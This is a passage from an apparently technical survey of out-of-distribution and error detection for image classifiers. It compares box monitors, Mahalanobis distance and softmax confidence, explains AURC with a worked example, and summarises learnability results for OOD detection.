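How detectors compare can also depend on whether they are meant to catch the classifier's errors or OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor from *Outside the Box* and four scores based on the classifier's output. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in the same way for OOD inputs. For every score that needed a threshold, they used the one that worked best on the test data, so the results describe what each score could achieve rather than what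 a user should expect.

The way to fit a detector also changes when the goal is to catch errors. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and in a plot such images appeared to lie outside the main clusters. Fitting a simple box monitor without misclassified training images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%. About 68% of its flags still fell on errors, though a statistical test found a slight decline in that share.

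Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made a larger comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They measured performance by the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). To compute it, they ranked the predictions by confidence, found the error rate among the most confident one, two, three and so on, and averaged these rates. If the ranked predictions are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong prediction came last, the AURC would be 0.0625. Lower is better, and a classifier can lower its AURC by making fewer errors as well as by ranking them last.

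The table gives the results for a ViT, multiplied by 1,000. Figures are comparable only within a row, because even a perfect ranking scores above zero when the classifier makes errors.

| Training data and test data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
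| Tissue slides, shifted data | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 456 | 470 |
| House numbers, new digits | 147 | 124 |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Softmax confidence did better than the Mahalanobis distance whenever the classes stayed the same, including on the medical images. The Mahalanobis distance did better on most, but not all, tests with new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods are mainly useful for far OOD. The table supports a slightly different reading, since the Mahalanobis distance also did better on two near-OOD tests, CIFAR-10 images and unseen digits, and worse on house numbers, which are far from CIFAR-100. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on ID images, which favours scores that detect unfamiliar inputs over scores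 that detect errors in general.

The comparison also depends on numerical precision. A confident ViT can produce probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the softmax result for CIFAR-10 was 3.48, worse than the result for the Mahalanobis distance. With 64-bit numbers it was 0.95, which is better. Anyone who claims that distance beats softmax confidence in a ViT should therefore report the precision used to compute the softmax.

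Detecting unfamiliar inputs separately from errors can still be useful. A two-class classifier that guesses on unfamiliar inputs may be right half the time, and an evaluation based on errors would give a monitor credit for accepting those correct guesses. Error detection also needs labelled test data that resemble future inputs, which are hard to obtain for shifts nobody has anticipated.

### What can be learned without OOD examples

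Li and colleagues' results raise the question of when a detector can work at all without knowing what the OOD inputs will be. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study this mathematically in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their setting, a learner sees only ID examples and must then separate new ID inputs from OOD inputs. OOD detection is *learnable* if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions that the assumptions allow, the learner can make its error as small as desired with enough examples.

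No detector can be perfect if the same inputs can come from both the ID and OOD distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a learner can still fail when the distributions don't overlap, which disproved an earlier conjecture. For example, ID and OOD inputs could lie in alternating stripes along a line. However many examples the learner has, the stripes could be narrower than the gaps between those examples, so the learner can't tell which kind of input belongs in a gap.

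Further assumptions make detection possible. The last column shows whether one can state in advance how many examples are enough.

| Assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | yes | if the size of the ID region has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and the density of either ID or OOD inputs changes smoothly | yes | if the size of the ID region has a known limit |
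| They do not overlap, and ID inputs have a density on a convex region | yes | no |

A convex region has no dents or holes, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure accepts an input only if no OOD distribution consistent with the assumptions and the training examples could have produced it. When a gap of τ separates the ID and OOD regions, the procedure accepts every input within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the ID region.

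Covering that region can take an enormous number of examples. If it is a ball of diameter R in n dimensions, covering it takes at least (R/τ)ⁿ patches of width τ. When R is ten times τ, that is 100 patches in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty. Real data may occupy a much smaller part of the space. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst case lacks.

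The width of the gap between ID and OOD inputs depends on both, so ID examples alone are not enough to confirm that a gap exists. The gap must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks embedded the dogs among the cats. More pictures of cats would not have created a gap between them.
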